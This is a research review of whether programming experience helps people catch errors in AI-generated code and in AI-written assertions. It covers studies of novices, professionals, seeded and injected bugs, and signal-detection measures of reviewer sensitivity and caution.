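# Reviewer experience and the ability to find errors in AI-written code

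## What a reviewer must detect, and how experience is measured

In code review, a reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it, reject it or ask for corrections. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a set of edits to the codebase (all of a project's source code) submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared version. For most of code review's history, a colleague wrote those edits. Now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs code and completes programming tasks with little step-by-step direction. A chat assistant only answers questions and supplies code, which the user has to place in the program.

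A reviewer is supposed to catch the errors in a change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It would be useful to know whether experienced developers catch more errors than beginners do, and whether people who learn to program with AI ever acquire the skill. Studies of AI-written code disagree about the effect of experience. Neither "catching an error" nor "experience" has a standard meaning, so it helps to know how each study defined them before comparing results.

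### What review asks of the reader

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) describes the usual code review process. A programmer uploads the changed files with a description. A review tool notifies the reviewers and can show them the old and new versions side by side. The reviewers comment on particular lines or on the whole change, and the programmer uploads a corrected version. This repeats until the reviewers approve the change or the programmer abandons it.

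Suppose a sports club wants members to be able to cancel a booking up to 24 hours before it starts, and the new code allows a cancellation only when more than 24 hours remain. The code runs and handles nearly every booking correctly. To catch the error, a reviewer has to know the club's rule, work out what the code does when exactly 24 hours remain, and notice that the two differ. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule will approve the change however well they read code, and so will one who knows the rule but skims the comparison.

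Good reviewers seem to check code against the solution they expect. In *Code Review Comprehension*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) watched ten experienced reviewers, chosen mostly on the recommendation of others, think aloud while reviewing 25 real changes from their own queues. In 23 of the 25 reviews, the reviewer first gathered context, most often from the pull request's title and description. Reviewers used this context to picture the solution they expected, and sometimes an ideal one, and then traced the code to see whether it matched. One reviewer read a title about counting a certain kind of delayed data fetch, guessed that the author would count the fetches per request and log the totals, and found code that did so.

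Knowing the codebase made this much faster. A technical lead who checked every change to her project moved through the code without stopping to think, which she credited to her knowledge of the system. She added that a completely new kind of change could still take her an hour.

The size of a change also affected how reviewers worked. The changes ran from 2 lines to more than 34,000 (the largest included a huge auto-generated file). Reviewers read small changes from top to bottom. They split large ones into chunks, sorted the parts by difficulty, or skimmed them and trusted the automated tests. Most experiments on AI-written code use short functions, snippets or a chat assistant's answers, so they test how carefully reviewers trace code but barely test how they decide where to look. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed no novices. They also planted no errors, so nobody knows how many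 defects these well-regarded reviewers missed.

### Scoring a reviewer

To score how well reviewers detect errors, a researcher has to know where the errors are. Researchers therefore usually add errors, called seeded defects, to the code on purpose. Programmers call a seeded defect a mutation when it is made by a small mechanical edit, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to".

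In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them developers, a human-written change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Each participant's copy contained one of two security flaws caused by failing to check user input. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone enters database commands into an input field. The other let a user enter a negative amount and profit from it. Of the 80 reviewers given the SQL flaw, 52 found it, compared with 14 of the 66 given the negative-amount flaw. The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the change contained a vulnerability, after which 20 more people found it and 60 still did not.

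Both versions had the same root cause, but their detection rates differed by a factor of three. A hit rate (the share of defective items that a reviewer rejects) therefore depends heavily on the defect, so comparing hit rates from different experiments is a poor way to compare two groups of reviewers.

The experiment also could not show who would have raised the same alarm over sound code, because every participant received a flawed change. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that people who check AI output can score well by suspecting everything if only their catches count. The remedy is to mix in sound items, ideally correct and incorrect versions of the same code, and to record the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that a reviewer wrongly rejects.

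Some researchers use quizzes instead. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (Peitek, Mucke and colleagues, 2023), 37 programmers read up to 32 short Java snippets. After reporting that they understood a snippet, participants saw an input and chose the output the code would produce. They got 74% right. This kind of quiz tests only the ability to trace code. It doesn't tell participants what the code is meant to do, so a high score doesn't show whether they would notice code that does something other than what was intended.

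The share of correct decisions can be a badly misleading summary of an experiment that includes both sound and defective items, even though it is the obvious one to use. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 changes, 20 of which are defective.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes rejected, of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Sound changes rejected, of 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 88% | 88% |
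| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | 0.98 |

Both are right 88% of the time, yet B lets ten defects through and A lets through four. (Someone who approved all 100 changes without opening them would be right 80% of the time.)

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, of which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, has a compact summary. Applied to review, the theory treats each change as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Defective changes give more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the reviewer rejects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative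 to the midpoint between them. Under the usual assumption that both distributions are bell curves of equal width,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. For A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is half of 0.44, or 0.22. For B, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.025) is −1.96, which gives a d' of 1.96 and a c of 0.98. A d' of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell defective from sound code at all, and a higher c means that the reviewer accepts more. So A and B distinguish good code from bad about equally well. They differ mainly in caution: B wants far more evidence of a problem before rejecting anything.

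A and B each make 12 mistakes, so which one a team should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed defect does five times as much harm as a needless rejection, A's mistakes add up to 28 units of harm and B's to 52. In the general rule that Peh and colleagues give for checking tasks, the best threshold rises with the proportion of sound items and with the harm done by a false alarm, and falls with the harm done by a miss. Assuming that correct decisions carry no extra reward, A's threshold is right for a team if a missed defect does about two and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection. B's is right if a needless rejection does about 1.7 times as much harm as a missed defect, which is probably true for few teams.

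These measures are awkward to use in small experiments. When a reviewer catches every defect or never raises a false alarm, z becomes infinite, which happens often when a test contains only a few defects. The standard correction adds half an item to each count and one to each total, so a reviewer who catches all 20 defects scores 20.5 out of 21. This keeps z finite but introduces some distortion. Because the numbers of defective and sound changes are so unequal, the person who approves all 100 changes unread gets a corrected d' of about 0.52 despite not telling any of them apart. A modest d' from a short test therefore deserves some suspicion. Peh and colleagues advise estimating each person's sensitivity across several checking tasks.

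### What counts as experience

Researchers may mean several different things by "expert". Years of programming and job level are the easiest to record, and both measure exposure. Proficiency is how well someone programs, which researchers can test or, much more easily, ask participants to rate for themselves. Expertise can also mean knowledge of the particular library or codebase that a change touches, or knowledge of security. The same person often ranks high on one of these measures and low on another. A developer with fifteen years in banking software may be close to a beginner when she reviews a particular pull request, because she is new to the library it uses and has never dealt with an attack.

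*Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022), a systematic review, includes 63 studies that took participants' experience into account. Only ten looked at experience with the specific kind of task. The most common standard measures were level of education, time in employment and self-report, which are all easy to collect. No study measured skill by performance on a task.

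Years of experience track developers' self-rated ability more closely than their measured code comprehension. The surveys in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) found a strong correlation between years of Java and self-rated Java expertise in all three samples of developers, but respondents reported both figures themselves. Peitek and colleagues scored participants on a comprehension test by correct answers per minute and found that common experience measures predicted the score poorly. Participants' ratings of themselves against their peers predicted it better, as did signs of eagerness to learn. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), years of Java had no reliable relation to accuracy. Self-perceived ability was reliably related to accuracy on questions about what code does and what it outputs, but not on questions about syntax.

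*Code Comprehension Confounders* (2021) is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. None of its three measures of experience was clearly related to comprehension, though self-comparison with others came closest. But nearly everyone did well (the average score was 17.3 and the best was 19), so there was little variation for experience to explain.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023), however, found evidence that experience does matter. In *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, they collected 49 studies that had tested whether programming experience affects the understanding of code. Of these, 37 found an effect and 12 did not. All 11 studies that they graded as strong evidence found one. They suspect that the results differ partly because of how each study measured experience and partly because of who took part, since experience varies little in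 a sample made up only of students. In the study by Peitek's group, 27 of the 37 participants were students, and the average participant had about three and a half years of professional programming, so its result is weak evidence about programmers with twenty years of experience.

### Experience and review before AI-written code

In the classic account of programming expertise, *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two kinds of knowledge that novices lack: "plans", which are generic fragments of code for stereotyped tasks, and "rules of discourse", which are the conventions for combining them. For example, an expert recognises a loop that adds up the numbers in a list as a single plan, while a novice has to work through it line by line. Two of their own empirical studies supported the proposal.

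In Peitek's eye-tracking experiment, the more effective programmers skipped more of the code, looked at each element for less time and went back less often, with lower cognitive load. Reading this way mostly helps reviewers, because it saves time on familiar code that they can spend on the unfamiliar parts. It might also make them more likely to miss a single wrong character inside a familiar loop, but this is a guess from the reading pattern, and a defect-detection experiment would have to test it.

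Years of experience were a poor predictor of whether reviewers found a security flaw. Braz and colleagues fitted a statistical model with about two dozen factors, and neither years as a professional developer nor years of Java was significant. The significant factors were the type of flaw, how often a person reviewed code, and whether they actively thought about vulnerabilities while writing their own. Each step up the scale of reviewing frequency was associated with odds of detection about 2.6 times as high. Familiarity with vulnerabilities, security courses and keeping up to date were each associated with finding the SQL flaw when the researchers tested them separately, but none stood out in the joint model. With so many overlapping factors and only 146 people, the model could easily have missed a modest effect of years of experience, but its results don't support a large one.

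Paul and colleagues studied code reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They compared 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect with 374 in which the defect was missed. Developers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss a defect. Long practice may make people careless, but it seems at least as likely that the busiest reviewers have less time for each change or receive the hardest ones. Historical records cannot show which explanation is right. However, the more often two developers had reviewed each other's work, the more likely they were to catch the defect.

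The type of defect mattered here too. Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible within a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function, and to miss those that required running the code or understanding more of the system. A short snippet cannot contain a flaw that depends on the rest of the system.

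## How beginners read generated code and respond to bugs in it

Students who have just finished a first programming course can follow simple programs, but they have seen very little professional code. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested whether these students can work out what generated code does. The 32 participants, all at Northeastern University, had completed one introductory Python course and no other computing course.

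Each student worked through five small problems. For each problem, the student first read a plain-language description of a function, with an example, and wrote down what the function should return for three inputs. The student then saw a function generated by Code Llama, a programming model from 2023, and wrote down what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the functions were correct, and the other half contained the model's own mistakes. The researchers told the students that the code might have bugs and that the study was about finding them.

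The students understood the descriptions far better than the code. An attempt counted as a success only if all three answers were right, which happened for 95 of 160 descriptions (59%) and 52 of 160 functions (32.5%).

| | Code understood | Code misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description understood | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| Description misunderstood | 12 | 53 | 65 |
| Total | 52 | 108 | 160 |

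Even when students understood what a function was for, they got the code wrong more than half the time. When students misunderstood the description, they got the code right in only 12 of 65 attempts. The strict scoring understates how well the students did, because about 81% of their individual answers about descriptions and 45% of those about code were right. Students who did not grow up speaking English did worse than the others on the descriptions, but not detectably worse on the code.

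### Why the students misread the code

One of the problems called for a function that reverses the letters of each word in a list and then sorts the list. This is one of Code Llama's faulty attempts, without its comments:

```python
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    return words
```

Given the list "pan", "tub", "arc", a correct function returns "but", "cra", "nap". This one returns "tub", "arc", "pan", because it reverses the words a second time after sorting them. To see this from the code alone, a reader has to know that `[::-1]` turns a word backwards and that square brackets around a `for` build a new list item by item (a list comprehension). In the original, a comment above the second reversal describes it as reversing the words again. A reader who knew no Python could have caught the mistake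 by comparing the comments with the description.

Zi and colleagues give three reasons why students failed: the style of the code was unfamiliar, they assumed that the code was correct, and they didn't know enough programming.

Code Llama tended to write compact, idiomatic Python, whereas a first course teaches general structures such as plain loops. Eighteen of the 32 students reported Python features they did not know, and one had never seen two colons used as they are in `[::-1]`. An expert has what Soloway and Ehrlich call a "plan" for such a line and recognises it whole, but these students had to decode it. Their difficulty may have little to do with AI, since an experienced colleague could have written the same line. The experiment included no human-written code for comparison.

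Functions that the researchers classed as complex were no harder for the students, as far as a sample of this size could show. This is some evidence against the explanation based on coding style, because list comprehensions counted as complex. But the classification was rough, because loops were also supposed to count as complex and the paper's example of a simple function contains one.

Comparing the students' two sets of answers suggests that they assumed the code was correct. At least once, 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code would return something else. Only three said they had assumed the code was correct. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output instead of checking it.

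That may be right, but a student who cannot read the code at all might also write down the intended result as a best guess. Such guesses are wrong only when the code is faulty, so they could also explain why the students did significantly worse on the faulty functions. The figure of 29 is also less striking than it looks, because each student gave 15 answers about code, and the count can include someone who misunderstood a description and gave the same wrong answer for correct code.

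Students report mixed trust in generated code. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 24 of 61 students said they trusted it to work, 24 said they distrusted it, and none chose "highly trust". Yet the novice software engineering students in *Beyond Correctness* (2026) rated 82.2% of 962 AI outputs as perfect and reported major errors in only five. Many of those outputs may well have been fine, so the ratings alone don't show that the students were careless.

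Lack of knowledge is the simplest of the three explanations. Thirteen of Zi's students came across library functions they did not know, and seven had trouble with fundamentals. One student saw a function that calls itself, an ordinary technique called recursion, thought it was probably a mistake, and answered that the code would crash. In a review, the same misunderstanding could lead someone to reject correct code.

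These results don't give a hit rate for beginners, because the students never had to accept or reject any code. Predicting the output is harder in one respect than noticing that something is wrong. Half of the students (16) reported code that looked wrong to them but whose output they could not predict. Ten of these 16 could say exactly where the code departed from the description, which would have been a useful review comment.

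### Repairing bugs planted in generated code

Beginners did much better when they knew that the code was broken and had to repair it. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students did a graded take-home lab of five tasks, from counting the negative numbers in a list to adding binary numbers, and had to solve two for credit. The researchers analysed 2,636 sessions, each a single student's attempt at one task.

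The students told a chat assistant what program they wanted. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The platform ran the assistant's code against hidden tests before showing it to the student. If the code failed, the student received it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, the platform sent it back to the same model with instructions to add a realistic bug. The model wrote five altered versions, and the student received the first that compiled but failed the tests. In about 7% of replies, none of the five did, and the student received the correct code.

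Most of the injected bugs were small mutations. In the counting task, one changed `count++` to `count += 2`, so the program counted every negative number twice. In a sorting task, another flipped a comparison, so the numbers came out in the wrong order. Because bugs were injected into nearly every correct answer, students could rarely finish a task by prompting alone.

The assistant's first reply to students contained a natural bug in about 1,250 sessions and an injected bug in about 1,140.

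| Response to a bug in the first reply | Natural bug | Injected bug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a new prompt first | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Edited the code first | 45.4% | 67.6% |
| Did neither | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Success after a new prompt | 43.3% | 87.7% |
| Success after editing | 63.3% | 92.2% |
| Success overall | 51.2% | 89.9% |
| Median size of edit, in characters | 24 | 4 |
| Average number of times students ran their edited code | 2.15 | 1.51 |

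The success rates after a new prompt are weak evidence about the students. When a student prompted the assistant again after an injected bug, the researchers counted a success if the new code passed the tests before the platform inserted another bug. The student would usually have seen another broken program. Because the assistant had already solved the task once, the 87.7% success rate mostly reflects how reliably GPT-4o-mini could solve it again.

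The success rates after editing are a better guide to what beginners can do. An edit counted as successful if the student got the program to pass without asking the assistant again, however many times they ran it. The median student ran their edited code only once after an injected bug, so most of them were probably not fixing it by blind trial and error. (This was a take-home lab, so some may have had help.)

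Injected bugs were probably easier because they sat in programs that were otherwise correct, and changing four characters was often enough to fix them. Many natural bugs, by contrast, began in the student's own request. When students responded to a natural bug in the first reply by writing a new prompt, they most often corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs and output) or added a requirement they had left out.

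The two kinds of bug also came from different tasks. The assistant's first reply failed on its own in 93% of sessions on binary addition, but in only 33% of sessions on counting negative numbers. The overall figures therefore partly reflect differences in task difficulty. Within each of the four tasks with enough data, students still succeeded more often after injected bugs, but they clearly preferred editing in only two. Pădurean and colleagues do not treat the comparison as evidence that one source of bugs is inherently harder, because injected bugs could appear only after the assistant had already produced a correct program.

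More importantly for code review, the students didn't have to discover that anything was wrong, because the hidden tests showed them that the program failed and on which case. A reviewer with good tests may get similar help, but many errors reach review because no test covers them. The study therefore measures how well beginners locate and repair a small fault once they know it exists, and it provides no hit rate or false alarm rate.

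About 52% of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to locate and fix, but about 64% said they understood their own code better than generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Many described the lab as good practice, but the researchers did not test whether the students' skills improved.

### Being told to expect bugs

Students in both studies knew that the code might be wrong. Zi's group told its participants to look for bugs, and Pădurean's group warned the class that the assistant was likely to make mistakes and asked them to read its code carefully. At work, reviewers usually get no such warning about a particular change. A warning can help. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a quarter of the participants who had at first missed the flaw found it after a warning.

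General instructions help too. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 participants reviewed a code change containing two vulnerabilities. Those told to focus on security detected more of them, and adding a checklist did not help further. However, every participant's change was vulnerable, so the instructions may have made participants better at telling vulnerable code from safe code, or only more willing to report a vulnerability.

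Knowing that an AI wrote the code may also help. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), 28 participants worked on faulty code from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, but the researchers told only half of them where it came from. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs and the other group 44.6%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Eleven of the 14 people who were not told never realised that an AI had written the code.

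It is unclear whether people read code more thoroughly when they think an AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners human-written Python to review and falsely labelled parts of it as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but the length of their eyes' jumps between fixations, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

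Together, these experiments suggest that beginners who had no warning would do worse at finding errors than Zi's students did, but how much worse is unknown. A test can also mislead people in ways that ordinary work would not. One of Zi's students, given a function that crashed on all three inputs, marked only one as a crash because three in a row looked like a trick question.

### Differences between beginners and more advanced students

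Neither Zi's group nor Pădurean's tested experienced programmers, so their results cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from inexperience. Professionals would presumably know what `[::-1]` does, but they too might expect a function to match its description. The programmers Peitek's group studied got 74% of outputs right, against about 45% for Zi's students, but they read different programs in a different language and chose their answers from a list, so experience is only one possible reason for the gap.

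In Zi's sample, the 12 students who had programmed before their course answered 48% of the questions about code correctly, compared with 44% for the 20 who had not. The difference was not significant, but both groups were beginners.

Researchers had already seen large differences in how beginners used AI. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in a first programming course solve a problem with Copilot and ChatGPT. Students who ran into difficulties accepted 34.1% of Copilot's suggestions, compared with 24.5% for the rest. One student accepted a line that added numbers to a nonexistent variable, then created the variable, although the task was to count the numbers, not add them. All but one of the 21 finished, and several of those who had struggled had what the researchers call an illusion of competence.

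Later work also suggests that finishing a task does not mean understanding it. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen and Jiang, 2025) reports an experiment with 24 students in which complete solutions from ChatGPT improved performance, especially for beginners, but did not consistently increase knowledge. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), a study of 78 novices, found that unrestricted AI use kept their programs working but weakened their ability to repair them later.

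Course marks may not reveal poor understanding. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) reports no significant difference in assignment scores between successive classes, even as AI use grew. But students could resubmit their work until it passed every test, so scores would have stayed high even if understanding had fallen.

Less experienced students also seem to ask AI for different things. In the eye-tracking study *Beyond the Prompt*, the less experienced novices tended to ask the AI for a summary of the code rather than ask it to clarify parts of the code or assess a summary they had written. *That's Not the Feedback I Need!* (2025) describes a gap between experienced and inexperienced students in how well they used AI feedback.

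Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, compared how beginners and more advanced students worked with a coding agent. Nine students from a first course and ten from an advanced software engineering course each had an hour to build a budgeting app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and changes whole programs on request. Replit hides the code by default, and only 7.4% of the students' recorded actions involved reading or editing code or logs. They mostly tried out the app, nearly always with ordinary inputs. Only 26 of their 1,164 interactions with it tested an unusual case, such as a negative number or an empty field.

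Nine of the ten advanced students read some of the code, compared with four of the nine beginners. Seven advanced students and one beginner referred to specific code or files when they asked the agent to fix something. Beginners more often sent vague complaints, such as that the buttons did not work. The groups were small, and the difference in the share of actions spent on code narrowly missed statistical significance. Nobody counted how many errors each group missed, so the advanced students may have read more code without catching more mistakes. Only two beginners edited any code, and they were the only beginners who considered themselves able to write and debug intermediate-level programs.

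## An experiment on judging generated assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali, Brun and Endres (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions that language models had written about short functions were correct. Two thirds of the programmers were professional developers, whereas the students studied by Zi's and Pădurean's groups were not professionals and never had to accept or reject code. About half of the assertions were wrong, so the experiment yields both a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

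### Reviewing assertions instead of code

An assertion is a line in a program stating something that should be true at that point. If it is false when the program runs, the program stops with an error. A postcondition is an assertion about what a function returns. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, give the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. In Python, its postcondition could be

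```python
assert ret in a and all(ret >= x for x in a)
```

where `a` is the list and `ret` is the value that the function returns. The result has to be in the list, and no number in the list may exceed it. This one line can check any version of the function, however long or convoluted the code is.

Without its second half, the assertion would still accept every correct result, but it would also accept the smallest number in the list. Such an assertion is incomplete because it lets some wrong results through. An assertion can also be incorrect, which means it raises an error on a correct result.

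In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues for putting such statements at the centre of AI-assisted programming, because AI now writes code faster than people can review it. The user would check a few lines about what the code should do, and a machine would check the code against them. Suppose someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. They might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or they might want both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. An assertion that every returned number occurs exactly once in the original list specifies the second result. Only the user knows which result they meant, so the proposal works only if users can tell a right assertion from a wrong one.

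Lahiri describes a case that had already given some reason to doubt reviewers' judgments. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but an empty output list satisfies it whatever the inputs are.

### The design and an example

Kaufman and Murali took their functions from HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had already used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write postconditions for these problems and tested them on hundreds of inputs each, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). Kaufman and Murali looked for functions with at least one correct assertion and one whose logic was wrong, leaving out assertions that were trivial or very long. This gave them 26 functions,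 each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

Participants saw a function, a plain-language description of it and one assertion. In four of the five comment conditions they also saw a comment explaining the assertion. The comment described the assertion exactly, or described a check that was stricter, looser, or stricter in some ways and looser in others. The researchers told participants to assume that the code was correct and asked whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately. Participants also rated how completely the assertion described that behaviour and how confident they were. Each participant was meant to judge ten assertions, and the analysis covers about 720 judgements.

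Even exact comments did not make participants more accurate than no comment. Comments that left out part of the assertion led to lower accuracy than exact comments, and to higher confidence than no comment.

The task was narrower than code review. Participants read one line about one short function, and they knew that the function worked. They did not have to navigate a codebase or a large change written by an agent.

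One of the functions, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. These were its two assertions, the correct one first:

```python
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Suppose the first list, `l1`, is 1, 1, 2 and the second, `l2`, is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a list containing a single 1. The first assertion checks that this 1 is in both input lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats, so it passes. The second assertion rebuilds the result from `l1` by keeping each value that is also in `l2` and that occurs exactly once in the returned list. Both 1s in `l1` meet these conditions, so the rebuilt list is 1, 1. This differs from the returned list, so the assertion raises an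 error even though the function's answer is correct.

The check `ret.count(value) == 1` counts values in the returned list, but the repeats are in `l1`. This is easy to overlook because the check looks like a guard against repeats. The description's two examples don't expose the mistake because their first lists have no repeats.

For this function, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion as correct, but only 10% recognised the wrong one as wrong. This was the largest such gap among the 26 functions. Each assertion received about 14 judgements on average, so the percentages probably represent 12 out of 13 people and 1 out of 10.

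Both versions also accept an empty list, the same gap the expert reviewers missed in Lahiri's example. Kaufman and Murali treated this as incompleteness, so they still counted the first assertion as correct. A strict participant might have rejected some "correct" assertions elsewhere in the experiment for leaving too much out, which would have raised the false alarm rate.

### Accuracy, confidence and time

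Overall, participants were right about 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was close to 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Participants' confidence therefore did not indicate which of their judgments needed rechecking.

Participants took 123 seconds on average when they caught a wrong assertion, compared with 97 seconds when they accepted one. For correct assertions, the times were similar whether participants judged them correctly (103 seconds) or incorrectly (108 seconds). Kaufman and Murali conclude that detecting errors takes effort. Participants might also have spent the extra time confirming errors they already suspected.

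In the terms of signal detection theory, rejecting a wrong assertion is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. Pooling everyone's answers gives a hit rate of 0.49 and a false alarm rate of 1 − 0.739, or 0.261. Sensitivity, d', and the criterion, c, are then

$$d' = z(0.49) - z(0.261) = -0.025 + 0.640 \approx 0.61$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(-0.025 - 0.640) \approx 0.33$$

The positive criterion means that participants leaned towards accepting assertions. With the same sensitivity and a threshold at the midpoint, they would have caught about 62% of the wrong assertions and rejected about 38% of the correct ones. Correcting the lean would therefore have raised their accuracy on equal numbers of each only slightly, from about 61% to 62%. Too much trust explains why most of their mistakes were accepting wrong assertions, but the larger problem was that they could barely tell wrong assertions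 from correct ones.

These values are only illustrative, because pooling treats 86 people as one reviewer and 26 different mistakes as one kind of defect. Pooling also tends to make d' too low if people differ in how readily they reject assertions. Results varied widely between functions, as five of them show. Kaufman and Murali picked these five for a follow-up study because they had the largest or smallest gaps in accuracy between the two versions.

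| Function | What it computes | Rejected the wrong assertion | Rejected the correct assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | The elements that two lists share | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| `has_close_elements` | Whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance | 17.6% | 23.1% |
| `match_parens` | Whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 82.4% | 81.8% |
| `any_int` | Whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the others | 75.0% | 17.6% |
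| `choose_num` | The largest even number in a range | 60.0% | 38.9% |

For the first three functions, participants could not tell the two versions apart. They accepted both versions of `common` and rejected both versions of `match_parens`. So participants tended to accept wrong assertions on average, but this tendency can reverse when an assertion looks suspicious. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't show whether trust in AI caused the tendency. Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, or that it may be harder to find a flaw in a logical statement than to confirm a sound one.

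The harm from this depends on how often the model is wrong. With the best of Endres's prompts, GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition 77% of the time. Suppose programmers reviewed 100 such assertions with the hit and false alarm rates of the experiment. They would accept about 57 of the 77 correct ones and 12 of the 23 wrong ones, so about 17% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong. They would also reject about 20 correct assertions along with 11 wrong ones.

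GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and later ones make different and probably fewer mistakes. They still had trouble with completeness in 2025. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, found that GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions for at most 17% of Python functions from real projects, and 43% of Java ones. In Prasetya and colleagues' test, none of 24 models got all 40 tasks right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, returned to the HumanEval functions with a stricter test, in which a model had to write a full specification in a formal language and pass a series of checks. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed for 28% of them. (A model could fail a check because it could not find a proof, so its specifications may have been better than that.)

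Stronger models have been released since the experiment. If they make fewer mistakes, reviewers will see fewer wrong assertions but may also catch a smaller share of them, because it is reasonable to demand more evidence before rejecting an assertion when nearly all of them are correct.

### How programmers reached their verdicts

To find out why people made mistakes, Kaufman and Murali asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table. Each saw three wrong assertions and two correct ones, all with exact comments. In 31 of the 50 cases, participants first formed an expectation from the description or comment and then read the code to check it, much as the experienced reviewers in Wurzel Gonçalves's study did.

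Many participants compared the assertion with the function clause by clause, looking for a missing or different requirement. This worked well for `any_int`, where participants noticed that the wrong assertion left out the requirement that all three numbers be integers. It is much less useful for `common`. The description requires elements that are common, unique and sorted, and the wrong assertion has a clause that seems to correspond to each word, but one of those clauses counts the wrong list.

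Other participants traced the assertion's logic from start to finish or tried examples. Some examples were ordinary inputs on which the assertion passed, and some were counterexamples, in which the function gave the right answer but the assertion failed. One participant realised that for the range from 3 to 3, which contains no even number, `choose_num` returns −1 but its assertion would raise an error.

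Participants judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times and used a counterexample in 18 of those cases. In 14 of the 18, they already suspected an error and used the counterexample to confirm it. This supports the idea that some of the extra time in the main experiment came after people suspected an error. It also suggests that errors like the one in `common` survive because most people have no reason to start searching when nothing looks wrong. Participants who thought an assertion was right only occasionally looked for a counterexample.

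Knowing which inputs to try would help. Kaufman and Murali discuss another faulty assertion, for `has_close_elements`. The assertion compares every pair of numbers in a list but skips pairs with equal values, presumably to avoid comparing a number with itself. Given the list 2.0, 2.0, the function should report that two numbers are close, but the assertion skips the only pair and raises an error. A list with a repeated value exposes both this mistake and the one in `common`.

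Intuition was the least reliable strategy. Participants relied on it at least partly in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in 7 of them, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may not have misled them, though, because they may have used it when they could not follow the assertion and would probably have done badly anyway.

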